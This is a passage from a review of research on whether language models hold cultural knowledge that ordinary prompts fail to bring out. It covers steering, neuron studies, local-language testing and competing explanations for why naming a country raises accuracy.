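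The vector worked better at layer 28 of 48 than in the middle layers. When it was combined there with a second vector at layer 20, which pushes the model towards English, the share of American or British answers fell by up to 4 percentage points on questions that offered such an answer. Han and colleagues conclude that training a model to align its languages suppresses some cultural knowledge without erasing it. They also found that models with stronger alignment responded less to steering, and they interpret the remaining loss as permanent. But failing to recover knowledge with one kind of vector doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

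Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* that steering can do better than naming the country for free writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret, such as one for olives and olive oil. They used 4,334 statements about 22 countries to identify the features that best distinguished the countries, then combined these features into a vector for each country.

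Two language models then judged responses to Veselovsky and colleagues' writing requests. For Gemma-2-9B, they rated the steered text more culturally faithful than the framed text in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. They also rated the steered text better at mentioning less common aspects of the culture in 53% of comparisons and worse in 17%. Combining the methods worked better still. For Egypt and Israel, steering beat the frame only when the prompt also named the country.

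Khanuja and colleagues take this as evidence that models have cultural knowledge that prompts don't bring out, and that the amount they miss varies by country. But the comparison favours steering. For each country, they chose the weakest steering that scored higher than the stated frame while keeping the text fluent, but didn't adjust the frame's wording in the same way. The judges also had no answer key, so a text could win by including a rare custom that was wrong.

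### Where models store cultural knowledge

Other researchers have tried to locate the information a model uses once the prompt names a country. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons that helped the models answer BLEnD questions about food, work and sport. Each neuron contributes one number to a layer's calculations. They excluded neurons that mainly responded to country names. The selected neurons made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly in the early and middle layers.

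Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy on BLEnD's other topics by 21 to 30 points. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 37.9%, but only to 63.6% when the researchers switched off the same number of random neurons. The models could still identify the country mentioned in a short passage almost perfectly. Since every BLEnD question names its country, a model must recognize the country and also have information stored elsewhere to answer correctly.

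The neurons don't seem to act as a general switch for culture. In Gemma-3-12B, the highest-scoring neuron helped on only 29% of the questions examined, spread over many countries and topics. The neurons also sometimes store more than cultural information. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching them off also lowered accuracy on a general common-sense test from 76.7% to 52.0%.

Where researchers find such neurons depends on their method. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separates neurons associated with a culture from those associated with its language, but finds that the separation is only partial. Yamamoto and colleagues tried a version of that method on Gemma-3-12B, but switching off the neurons it identified had almost no effect on accuracy.

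The choice of country may happen later than the recall of facts. Veselovsky and colleagues copied the last token's activations from framed prompts into unframed ones, one layer at a time. The local answer became most likely when they did this between about layers 23 and 30. But these activations came from the same question, so they may already have contained the answer as well as the country. The averaged steering vector avoids this problem.

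Arif and colleagues measured how far naming each of 75 countries moved the activations of three models at the point where the model starts its answer. Naming the United States moved the activations least in all three, which suggests that the models were already close to an American default. Countries whose names moved the activations further also tended to have larger gains in free-form advice, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. Without the English-speaking countries, the correlations were still between 0.40 and 0.59, so the contrast between those countries and the rest doesn't fully explain them.

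In another experiment, Arif and colleagues named the country but added a false statement about its customs, such as that Indonesian hosts open presents immediately. The models usually followed the false statement. The researchers then stopped Llama and Gemma from using it when answering. On questions the models had answered correctly from the country's name alone, this raised the share of good answers from 25.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% for Gemma. On the other questions, the share stayed below 26%.

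The return of the right answers adds to the evidence that models don't always give the best answer they can about a named country. The return itself is unsurprising, because a prompt doesn't change what a model has stored, and blocking a sentence is much like deleting it.

### Knowing an association and using it

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) tests separately whether models know that something belongs to a culture and whether they use that knowledge in a decision. One decision question asks whether a festival should choose a Chinese person, a white American or either to speak about feng shui. The matching knowledge question asks which of the two, if any, is most associated with feng shui.

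For each kind of question, they compared a version that includes the related group with one that replaces it with an unrelated group. If *a* and *b* are the two people and *c* is the neutral option, the score for a decision is

S = log [P(c) / (P(a) + P(b))], and ΔS = S(related group present) − S(related group absent).

A negative ΔS means including the related group makes the model more likely to choose one of the two people. The same calculation for the knowledge questions gives ΔK.

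In all eight models, ΔK was 3.3 to 6 times as large as ΔS. This ratio compares changes in log odds, not amounts of knowledge, though Floro and Benedetto write that models know three to six times more than they act on. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B chose the related group on 89% of knowledge questions but in only 26% of decisions.

They then looked for attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, that link a group to the cultural item. They found two or three in each model, between layers 7 and 16. Disabling the link in these heads weakened both effects:

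| Model | Tuned, decision | Tuned, knowledge | Base, decision | Base, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −23.5% | −26.6% | −9.0% | −42.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −12.3% | −12.3% | −17.4% | −19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.4% | −31.1% | −14.5% | −36.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −13.2% | −4.8% | −13.8% | −21.6% |

The heads seem to help models recall the association as well as use it. Disabling them reduced the effect on knowledge more than the effect on decisions in six models, and reduced both equally in the tuned Mistral Nemo. If the heads only controlled whether a model used its knowledge, disabling them should have affected its decisions but not its answers to the knowledge questions, and only the tuned Gemma came close to this pattern. Disabling random heads in the same layers of the tuned models changed almost nothing. Doubling or tripling the strength of the link in these models raised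 the share of decisions that favoured the related group by only 1 to 3 points.

Floro and Benedetto suggest that this gap between knowledge and decisions explains the explicit–implicit gap. But their decision questions already name the groups, so the models don't have to infer them. A model may also answer "either" because it treats choosing a speaker by ethnicity as unfair, even if it has recalled the association. The gap appears in base models too, so instruction tuning can't be its only cause.

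## Does naming the culture bring out all that the model knows?

If a model still answers wrongly when the prompt names the culture, it may not know the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something else about the prompt without adding any facts. If accuracy rises, the model knew more than its score with the culture named suggested. Researchers have mostly tried changing the language of the question, which sometimes helps, but some errors remain in every language tried.

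### The same framed question in two languages

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested 79 models on questions about places where people speak one of 13 languages, including Chinese, French, Nepali and Telugu. Every cultural question began with "In" and the country's name, so the country was clear in both the original language and English. The questions came from regional tests, many based on local exams. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English, and native speakers removed poor translations and questions that needed no local knowledge. This left 6,093 questions, ranging from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean.

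A model's scores in two languages depend on how well it reads each language as well as on how easily it recalls local facts in each. To estimate the effect of reading ability, the researchers also used 2,058 culture-neutral questions from a translated version of MMLU. They then calculated

local-language advantage = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on neutral questions).

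The cultural and neutral questions differ in difficulty, so the researchers compared abilities instead of raw accuracies. They used the Rasch model, which gives each question a difficulty *b* and each language model an ability θ, here with a separate ability for each language and type of question. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

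On neutral questions, the models did better in English in almost every case, with a mean difference of −0.79. On cultural questions, the results were mixed. After the subtraction, the local language had the advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The averages, grouped by how much text and data exist in each language (least first), were:

| Languages | Cultural questions, local − English | Neutral questions, local − English | Local-language advantage |
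|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −0.27 | −1.22 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.26 | −0.95 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.07 | −0.76 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | +0.22 | −0.54 | 0.77 |

(Some rows differ by 0.01 because of rounding.)

For Telugu and Nepali, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, lowering its ability by 1.22, as on the neutral questions, would reduce that chance to 23%. A drop of 0.27, as on the cultural questions, would reduce it only to 43%. Zhang, Fei and colleagues conclude that the local language gives models better access to local knowledge, but that their weaker command of the language often hides this.

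In this example, however, the models still answer more questions correctly in English. The advantage of 0.95 means that switching to Telugu or Nepali lowers their scores less on cultural questions than on neutral ones. A positive advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that switching to the local language raises the score on cultural questions.

This was true of the four closed models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) in most languages. It was also true of five smaller models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. An English prompt that names the country seems to leave some of these models' knowledge unused.

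### Problems with the subtraction

The method assumes that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty. But the neutral questions were written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on neutral questions and the English score on cultural ones, and both effects make the local language look better on cultural questions relative to neutral ones.

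Let *p* be the model's disadvantage in the local language, *a* the true local-language advantage on cultural questions, and *t* the added difficulty of a translated question. The neutral difference is then −*p* − *t*, and the cultural difference is −*p* + *a* + *t*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

measured advantage = *a* + 2*t*.

The measured advantage averages about 0.75 across the 13 languages, so a *t* of only 0.2 would account for more than half of it.

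Native speakers found serious errors in 0% to 7% of the cultural translations, depending on the language, and the researchers kept only questions with the top rating. This removes mistranslations, but a faithful translation can still be harder than the original, for instance if it replaces a common local word with a rare English spelling. Models may also have seen the original questions during training, since MMLU and many regional tests are public. That would raise scores in English on neutral questions and in the local language on cultural ones, which would also inflate the result.

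The result also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the neutral questions and 40% of the cultural ones in English, and guesses among four options on the rest. In the local language, it reads less well and loses 30% of the answers it knew in each set. Its accuracy falls from 85% to 67% on neutral questions and from 55% to 46% on cultural ones. In log odds, the scale that the Rasch model uses, the drops are 1.03 and 0.36. The subtraction would show a local-language advantage of 0.67, even though the model lost the same share of its knowledge in both sets.

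This example uses invented numbers and only applies if the cultural questions are harder, but it shows that the method could partly explain the positive results in 98% of cases. The closed models' higher scores in the local language are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the neutral questions, although translation and earlier exposure could still affect those scores.

*Where's Waldo?* (2026) examined whether models favour information from documents in the language of the question, and found little evidence that this preference differed between culturally specific and neutral questions. However, it measured agreement between answers rather than accuracy, so a model could show no such difference and still be more accurate in the local language.

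### Short answers in the matching language

The local language can also help when models write their own answers. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, gave eight models short-answer questions from BLEnD that named the country. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia, but about one point lower in Persian on questions about Iran.

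Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 70 on questions about China in English and 76 in Chinese. On the corresponding questions about the United States, it scored 83 in English and 82 in Chinese. A general advantage for Chinese would have raised both scores, so the improvement depends on the language matching the culture.

Some of the improvement may come from how replies are marked. BLEnD marks English replies against translations of local people's answers. The name of an Indonesian snack may have several English translations, so a correct reply can fail to match the listed answers, which would make models look less knowledgeable in English.

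Ying and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the five most active neurons in each layer for the local-language and English versions of each question, then calculated what share of the local-language set was missing from the English set. Where the local language improved accuracy, this share tended to be higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States, except in Spanish. The researchers suggest that the neurons found only in the local-language set help the models use knowledge that English doesn't fully bring out, but they didn't test whether switching off these neurons removed the local-language advantage.

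Models sometimes answer questions about a culture better in another language than in the local one. *CUS-QA* (2025) tested models on open-ended questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Czech generally worked best for questions about Czechia, but English worked better than the local language for Slovakia and Ukraine. On questions about Slovakia, the Llama 3 models also did better in Czech than in Slovak. How well a model handles a language can therefore matter more than whether the language matches the culture.

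Ye and colleagues showed with their x1 models that the language a model reasons in can also affect its score. Testing a model in one language, with one way of answering, can therefore miss part of what it knows.

### Adding facts to the prompt

Even when the prompt names a culture, a model can get the question wrong because it lacks the fact or because it still answers for another country, as some American answers on LocQA suggest. If missing facts are the main problem, adding them to the prompt should raise accuracy.

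Sadallah and colleagues tested this on ArabCulture with six base models of up to 3 billion parameters. The prompts already named the region and country. The researchers added five factual sentences in Arabic to each prompt, which GPT-4o had written based on the item's opening sentence, topic and country.

Accuracy rose for most of the Qwen and Llama models, most of all for Qwen2.5-3B, but it fell for Qwen2.5-0.5B and didn't change for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suggest that Gemma didn't improve because its developers trained it mainly on English, but the drop for the smallest Qwen model shows that multilingual training doesn't guarantee an improvement. A model also has to understand the added facts and use them to choose an answer.

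The facts may not always have helped answer the question. GPT-4o wrote them from the opening sentence and topic, without being asked for facts that would decide between the three options, and it sometimes gets ArabCulture items wrong itself. A model whose score didn't change may therefore still have lacked relevant knowledge. A higher score doesn't show whether the facts were new to the model, which was also true of the topic summaries in Chomphooyod and colleagues' test.

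Missing knowledge is still a likely cause of many errors on the test. GPT-4o answered 97.8% of the Nile Valley items correctly when the custom also existed in other countries, but 87.1% when it was specific to one country. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-72B on Levant items, where it scored 86.7% on shared customs and 69.9% on country-specific ones. Less widespread customs probably appear in fewer texts, so models have fewer chances to learn them.

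### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Even recent models have trouble describing how norms differ between societies named in the prompt. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared models' estimates with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and kissing, were in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each named society, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

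These questions ask about average opinions, but the survey gives a number to check each estimate against. The researchers measured how widely the estimates varied between societies, compared with the survey ratings, and whether the models identified which societies were more accepting:

| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the survey's | Average correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
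| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models understated the differences between societies and were poor at ranking them by how acceptable a behaviour was. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models did better on behaviours many people consider vulgar. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking. But all four models were good at judging which behaviours were more acceptable within a single society, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

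The small differences between societies in the models' estimates don't by themselves show that the models contain knowledge that the prompt didn't bring out. Someone who is unsure how two countries differ can reduce their average error by keeping their estimates close together. Based on the averages in the table, widening the differences in GPT-5's estimates to match the real ones would increase its squared error, because it too often puts societies in the wrong order.

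Asking in the survey's local language helped somewhat. In a test on 16 societies, it restored 22% to 69% of the missing variation and raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12. For Claude Opus 4.6, the variation rose from 41% to 82% of the survey's, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so much of the added variation didn't match the real differences. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries when prompted in either English or Arabic.

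The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But when the researchers compared the ratings with actual survey answers from the 90 societies, the American answers ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. The models seem to have defaulted to their own estimates of American norms.

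Eriksson and colleagues write that they can't tell whether the models lacked information about these societies or whether the prompts failed to bring it out. The survey relied on volunteers, mostly students, instead of representative samples. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its match with students' ratings, so the choice of participants probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

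### Customs that models fail to list

Multiple-choice and short-answer tests give a model only one chance to show what it knows, while Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, gave models many. They asked 19 people in Indonesia and 9 in Nigeria to use a tool that suggested questions about their cultures and highlighted answers that its language model had low confidence in. The participants could rewrite the questions and add their own answers, which produced 586 answers for Indonesia and 521 for Nigeria.

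The researchers then had models list up to 100 answers to each question, ten at a time, and calculated

recall = local people's answers found in the model's list / all local people's answers.

DeepSeek R1, the best of seven models, recalled 85% of the Indonesian answers and 82% of the Nigerian ones. GPT-4o recalled 66% and 70%. One answer R1 missed was *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo where people of different social status eat together.

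With web search, GPT-4o's recall fell from 69.7% to 54.8% for Nigeria, which almost certainly wasn't chance. It also fell from 65.9% to 61.9% for Indonesia, though that drop could be chance. Ziems and colleagues conclude that much of this information is hard to find online, and suggest that search may also have directed the model towards better-known customs. If so, GPT-4o with search left out some customs it could name without it, and its lower score understates what the model knew.

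Even 100 failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks a fact. Many of the questions are broad, so a model that knows about *baseprah* could list 100 other customs instead. Asking directly what *baseprah* means would be a better test. GPT-4o may also have marked some answers as missing by mistake. It judged whether the lists contained each answer, and it agreed with a human check 85% of the time.

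Training results also hint that models can know more than their framed scores show. Training on the collected answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BLEnD from 56.0% to 62.5% for Nigeria and from 66.5% to 73.6% for Indonesia. Training on a separate set of local answers, to fixed questions, raised the Indonesian score almost as much, to 73.2%. Because different answers produced similar gains, the training may have helped the model use what it already knew as well as teaching it new facts. But the same training barely changed Qwen2-7B's score for Nigeria and slightly lowered it for Indonesia.

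A model can lack a custom that everyone in one village knows and still outscore individual locals on questions about the whole country. In *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human baseline by more than 10% on Indonesian questions that required several steps of reasoning. The paper suggests that training data covers Indonesia's regions more evenly than one person's experience does.

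### What framed accuracy can establish

Framed accuracy includes lucky guesses, so it needs correcting. If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% on four-option questions means it answered about 60% from knowledge. If it guesses as well as Chiu and colleagues' word-association method, which scored 40.4%, that share falls to about 50%. Framed accuracy gives a lower bound on what the model knows if it is properly corrected for guessing and the marking is reliable.

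A model may know more than its score shows when the prompt names the culture, because another prompt may bring out different answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions from knowledge in English and 55% in the local language, with 45% answered in both. It then knows the answers to at least 70% of the questions (60 + 55 − 45).

Researchers have to control for guessing here too, because a model that knows nothing and guesses independently in both languages would get about 44% of four-option questions right in at least one language.

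## Does the gain show stored knowledge that ordinary prompts miss?

A model sometimes answers a plain question wrongly but gets it right after "I live in Turkey", even though those four words contain no facts about Turkish customs. Four views could explain this gain. The hidden-knowledge view is that the model knew the answer all along and the plain question failed to bring it out. The ambiguity view is that the plain question was incomplete. The guessing view is that the added words made guessing easier, and the linking view is that the model doesn't connect facts that it can state separately. Supporters of these views disagree partly about how models work and partly about what counts as knowing.

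### The hidden-knowledge view

Veselovsky and colleagues make the strongest case for this view, writing that models contain cultural knowledge that "may not naturally surface" when the prompt doesn't state the context. They criticize research that uses only unframed prompts, citing a 2023 paper whose title warns readers not to trust ChatGPT when their question isn't in English. They accept the warning but object that it "erroneously implies that this knowledge does not exist within language models". In their steering experiments, a vector made only from questions about names also improved answers on other topics, which supports their view.

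Chomphooyod and colleagues make a weaker claim. They suggest that models train on sources such as Wikipedia, which may cover Southeast Asia well, and that some of this knowledge may stay unused until a suitable prompt brings it out. Their results give this little support, since naming the culture barely changed the scores, and the researchers attribute most errors to missing knowledge. For example, all 17 models in their study failed to tell sour laksa from spicy laksa, two versions of a noodle soup.

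The main problem with the hidden-knowledge view is that a model's accuracy when the prompt names the culture already shows what it knows. If two models do equally well when the prompt names Turkey, a difference between their gains reflects only how often each assumes the user means Turkey when the prompt doesn't name it.

Supporters can reply that a question in Turkish or Japanese almost identifies the country, so a model that knows the local answer but gives a foreign one has failed to use what it knows, as GPT-4o did with the orange pumpkin. This reply doesn't work for questions in English, because English is a weak clue to where a user lives. Yet the gain in Veselovsky and colleagues' test was typically larger for the American questions, which were all in English, than for the others.

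### The ambiguity view

Mor-Lan and colleagues start from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers normally leave out whatever seems obvious. A person in Madrid who asks a passer-by for the emergency number doesn't need to add "in Spain". A language model has no such surroundings to rely on, so a prompt that names the country is a different question from one that doesn't. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can answer) from its propensities (what it assumes). When no country is named and the model answers for a default one, the answer shows what the model assumes, but doesn't show that it failed to recall the fact for another country.

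In an extreme case, a model that perfectly recalls every custom in five countries could still gain 80 percentage points when the prompt names the country. Suppose it receives questions in English that have a different right answer in each country, and each country is equally likely to be the one intended. If it gives one answer per question, it will match the answer key 20% of the time on average. Naming the country raises its score to 100%.

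But ambiguity doesn't explain every default answer. On LocQA, models sometimes gave the American answer instead of the local one in other languages, and they still gave some American answers when the prompt stated a different country. Mor-Lan and colleagues write that if a model knows a local fact but follows American norms instead, its knowledge is "effectively erased". They agree with Veselovsky and colleagues that models often hold the local fact, but the two groups differ over whether the model has trouble retrieving it or chooses the wrong country.

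### The guessing view

Mukherjee and colleagues warn that some effects of cultural prompts may be a "placebo effect" that any added words would cause. In the preprint's abstract, they also questioned using such prompts to adapt a model to a culture, but they left this out of the published abstract.

The guessing view is strongest when it combines two explanations. Random disturbance and changes in refusals could account for gains of a few points. The large gains come mostly from two-option tests, where a model can pick the answer it associates with the named culture. Neither explanation requires the model to know facts about the culture, such as what people in Turkey drink.

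This view can't explain the whole gain, because the gain remained when Veselovsky and colleagues used five options and when Arif and colleagues asked for free-form advice. Schäfer and colleagues found that irrelevant details sometimes shifted a model's ratings more than demographic details did, but that demographic details had more systematic effects.

A model that picks rakı by association has still learned that rakı comes from Turkey. That is less than learning that rakı is the most common alcoholic drink there, but it means the answer isn't pure luck.

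### The linking view

Miao and colleagues conclude that models store cultural facts "in isolation" and don't link them. A model may identify a user as French and be able to state that France uses Celsius, yet answer that user in Fahrenheit. On this view, the model fails to connect the facts even if it can easily recall each one, whereas the hidden-knowledge view assumes that some facts are hard to recall. The best evidence is that instructing the largest models to infer the user's background first was nearly enough to make them connect the facts. Miao and colleagues describe the smaller models' remaining failures as an intrinsic limitation.

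Neither of their two tasks asks directly which units a country uses, so a small model that doesn't know could look as if it knows but fails to connect two facts. This applies especially to Llama-3.2-11B, which often chose the wrong unit even after the user had stated the country.

The linking view is also limited to errors on prompts that contain evidence of the user's country, such as a conversation full of French names and postal codes or a question written in Japanese. A bare English question contains no such evidence, so the view can't explain the gain there.

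### Competence, performance and task demands

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction prominent in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with one student who lacks competence but passes a test by cheating, and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. The framed model is like the cheating student on the guessing view, while the unframed model is like the anxious student on the hidden-knowledge view. The paper argues that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes and rarely to excuse failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single success or failure doesn't show whether a model has an ability.

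Where to look for a model's competence is less obvious. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking at the probabilities the model assigns to strings of text and treating its answers to prompts as performance. This helps when a model can't follow a test's format. It doesn't settle the dispute about frames, because the probability of "rakı" also depends on the text before it, and a researcher still has to decide whether that text should mention Turkey.

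Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied what psychologists call task demands, which are difficulties in a test that are separate from the ability it measures. These can make a young child fail a test of something the child understands. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each of four abilities. To test grammar, for example, the more demanding method asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, while the less demanding method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each.

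The models generally scored higher with the less demanding method, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. The effect of size on this difference was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. Guessing may explain part of the difference for analogies, since a weak model can pick a correct option that it would never write. Guessing is a less likely explanation for grammar, where both methods gave the model two sentences.

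The explicit–implicit gap also shrinks with model size. If working out the user's country is a task demand, an obstacle separate from the knowledge being tested, then scores on prompts that don't name the country understate small models' knowledge more than large models'. Inferring the country is such an obstacle in a test of facts about Turkey, but it is part of the ability being measured in a test of how well a chatbot serves users in Turkey. Hu and Frank didn't study cultural facts.

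### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give hidden knowledge a precise meaning. They describe a fact by its subject, relation and object, such as France, capital and Paris. For a question *q* about the fact, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = (1/|Ω|) Σ_{(a, b) in Ω} 1{S(q, a) > S(q, b)}.

Ω is the set of pairs, each with a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*, and S is a method of scoring answers. K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question.

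An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

In one example, researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which company made the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability in three of those pairs. A simple classifier that read the model's activations ranked all eight correctly.

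Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, topics they chose because the answers are hard to guess. The internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external one (57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama). In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

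By this definition, the gain from naming a culture isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because framed and unframed accuracy both measure output. The unframed question also isn't a rewording of the framed one, because it leaves out Turkey, the subject of the fact. The relation is the most common alcoholic drink, and the object is rakı. A proper test would name Turkey and check whether the model's activations rank rakı higher than its output does.

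Gekhman and colleagues' results are still relevant to the hidden-knowledge view. They include Gemma-2-9B, the model that Veselovsky and colleagues steered, and suggest that such models can hold facts they fail to produce even when the question is complete. But some of this knowledge may be less hidden than it seems, because the study used only one wording per question. Asking the model whether a given answer was true also revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely the model was to write that answer.

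### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish two causes of factual errors. The model may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it (a lost key). They test which cause applies without looking inside the model, so they can include models whose parameters are secret.

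The researchers extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the passage that precedes each fact, which averages about 116 words and doesn't contain the answer. The model then had to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, the model had to say where the band Oasis played its first gig or, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passes a question if it gets eight attempts and more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

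Writing *g*(*q*) for the share of correct answers to question *q*, the two definitions are:

- The model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage tests.
- The model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

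Part of this difference comes from the definitions, since passing one test of two is easier than passing four of four. Suppose a model passes each test 90% of the time, independently, whether the test measures storage or recall. It would count as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴). Comparing questions with their reversed versions avoids much of this problem. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse when they could choose from options, so they could recognize answers that they failed to recall.

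These results make it plausible that some errors about named cultures are also failures of recall. Local customs, like rare facts, are described in few texts. Chomphooyod and colleagues infer a lack of cultural knowledge when a model gets an item wrong in both English and a local language, but a model that had stored the fact and couldn't recall it would also get both wrong. Still, Calderon and colleagues tested facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia, and they warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere. Many household customs may never have appeared in any model's training text.

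Their storage test also resembles a stated frame, because it adds context that doesn't contain the answer. But a cultural frame can both help the model recall a fact and change which fact the question asks for. The passage added in their test can help with recall but can't change what the question asks for, because they discarded any question with more than one possible answer.

### What each view means by knowing

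The views disagree partly because they mean different things by knowing. On the hidden-knowledge view, a model knows an answer if even one prompt brings it out without containing it, which is close to what Calderon and colleagues call encoding. On the guessing view, a model knows an answer only if the answer survives irrelevant changes and doesn't depend on the options, which is closer to their definition of knowing. On the ambiguity view, only answers to complete questions count as evidence either way. On the linking view, using knowledge is a separate ability from having it, so a model can know where the user lives and what people do there and still answer wrongly.

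A model could store a fact without knowing it reliably. For example, it might name rakı when the prompt says "I live in Turkey" but change its answer when the prompt also mentions a house number.

### From a right answer to stored knowledge

The argument for hidden knowledge has five steps:

1. Without the frame, the model gives a wrong answer.
2. With the frame, it gives the right one.
3. The frame doesn't contain the right answer.
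4. The model must therefore have stored it.
5. The ordinary prompt therefore failed to bring out something the model knew.

The third step holds for "I live in Turkey" but not for a prompt that includes a summary of the topic. The fourth depends on how easily a model could guess. Suppose that before the test there is an even chance that the model knows the fact, that a model with the fact always answers correctly, and that a model without it is right with probability *g*. After one right answer, the probability that the model knows the fact is

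1 / (1 + *g*).

| Type of question | Chance that a guess is right (*g*) | Probability that the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, and the model rejects the American one | 100% | 50% |
| Two options, random guess | 50% | 67% |
| Four options, guess by word association | 40% | 71% |
| Four options, random guess | 25% | 80% |
| Free answer about an obscure fact | 1% | 99% |

(The 40% is the score of Chiu and colleagues' word-association method, and the 1% is invented.)

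In the top row, the right answer is no evidence that the model knows the fact, because a model without the fact would have given it too. In the bottom row, one right answer is nearly enough to show that the model knows the fact. For example, a model that writes *baseprah* when asked about communal meals in Borneo has almost certainly learned the word from its training text.

Many questions together give stronger evidence than one. On Veselovsky and colleagues' five-option questions about Turkey, Gemma-2-9B scored 84.1% when the prompt named the country. Suppose that whenever the model lacked the answer, it could only reject the American option and guess among the other four. To reach that score, it would have needed a better basis than guessing on about 79% of the questions. That basis could still be an association between a word and a country.

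Pandey and colleagues note that writing an answer is harder than choosing one. A correct written answer is therefore good evidence that the model knows the fact, but a wrong one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Where the first four steps hold, they show only that the model has the fact. Only the fifth step depends on the unframed answer, and it requires that the unframed prompt made clear which country was meant. A plain question in English or Spanish usually doesn't do this, while one in Japanese comes much closer.

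The clearest evidence for the fifth step therefore comes from prompts that indicate the country without naming it. In Miao and colleagues' small test in other languages, Qwen3-VL-32B easily inferred the country but still gave many prices in dollars. It had probably learned the local currencies, since it used dollars far less often when the conversation contained more cues. This supports the claim that ordinary prompts can miss stored knowledge, although the linking view explains the result at least as well as a failure of recall does.

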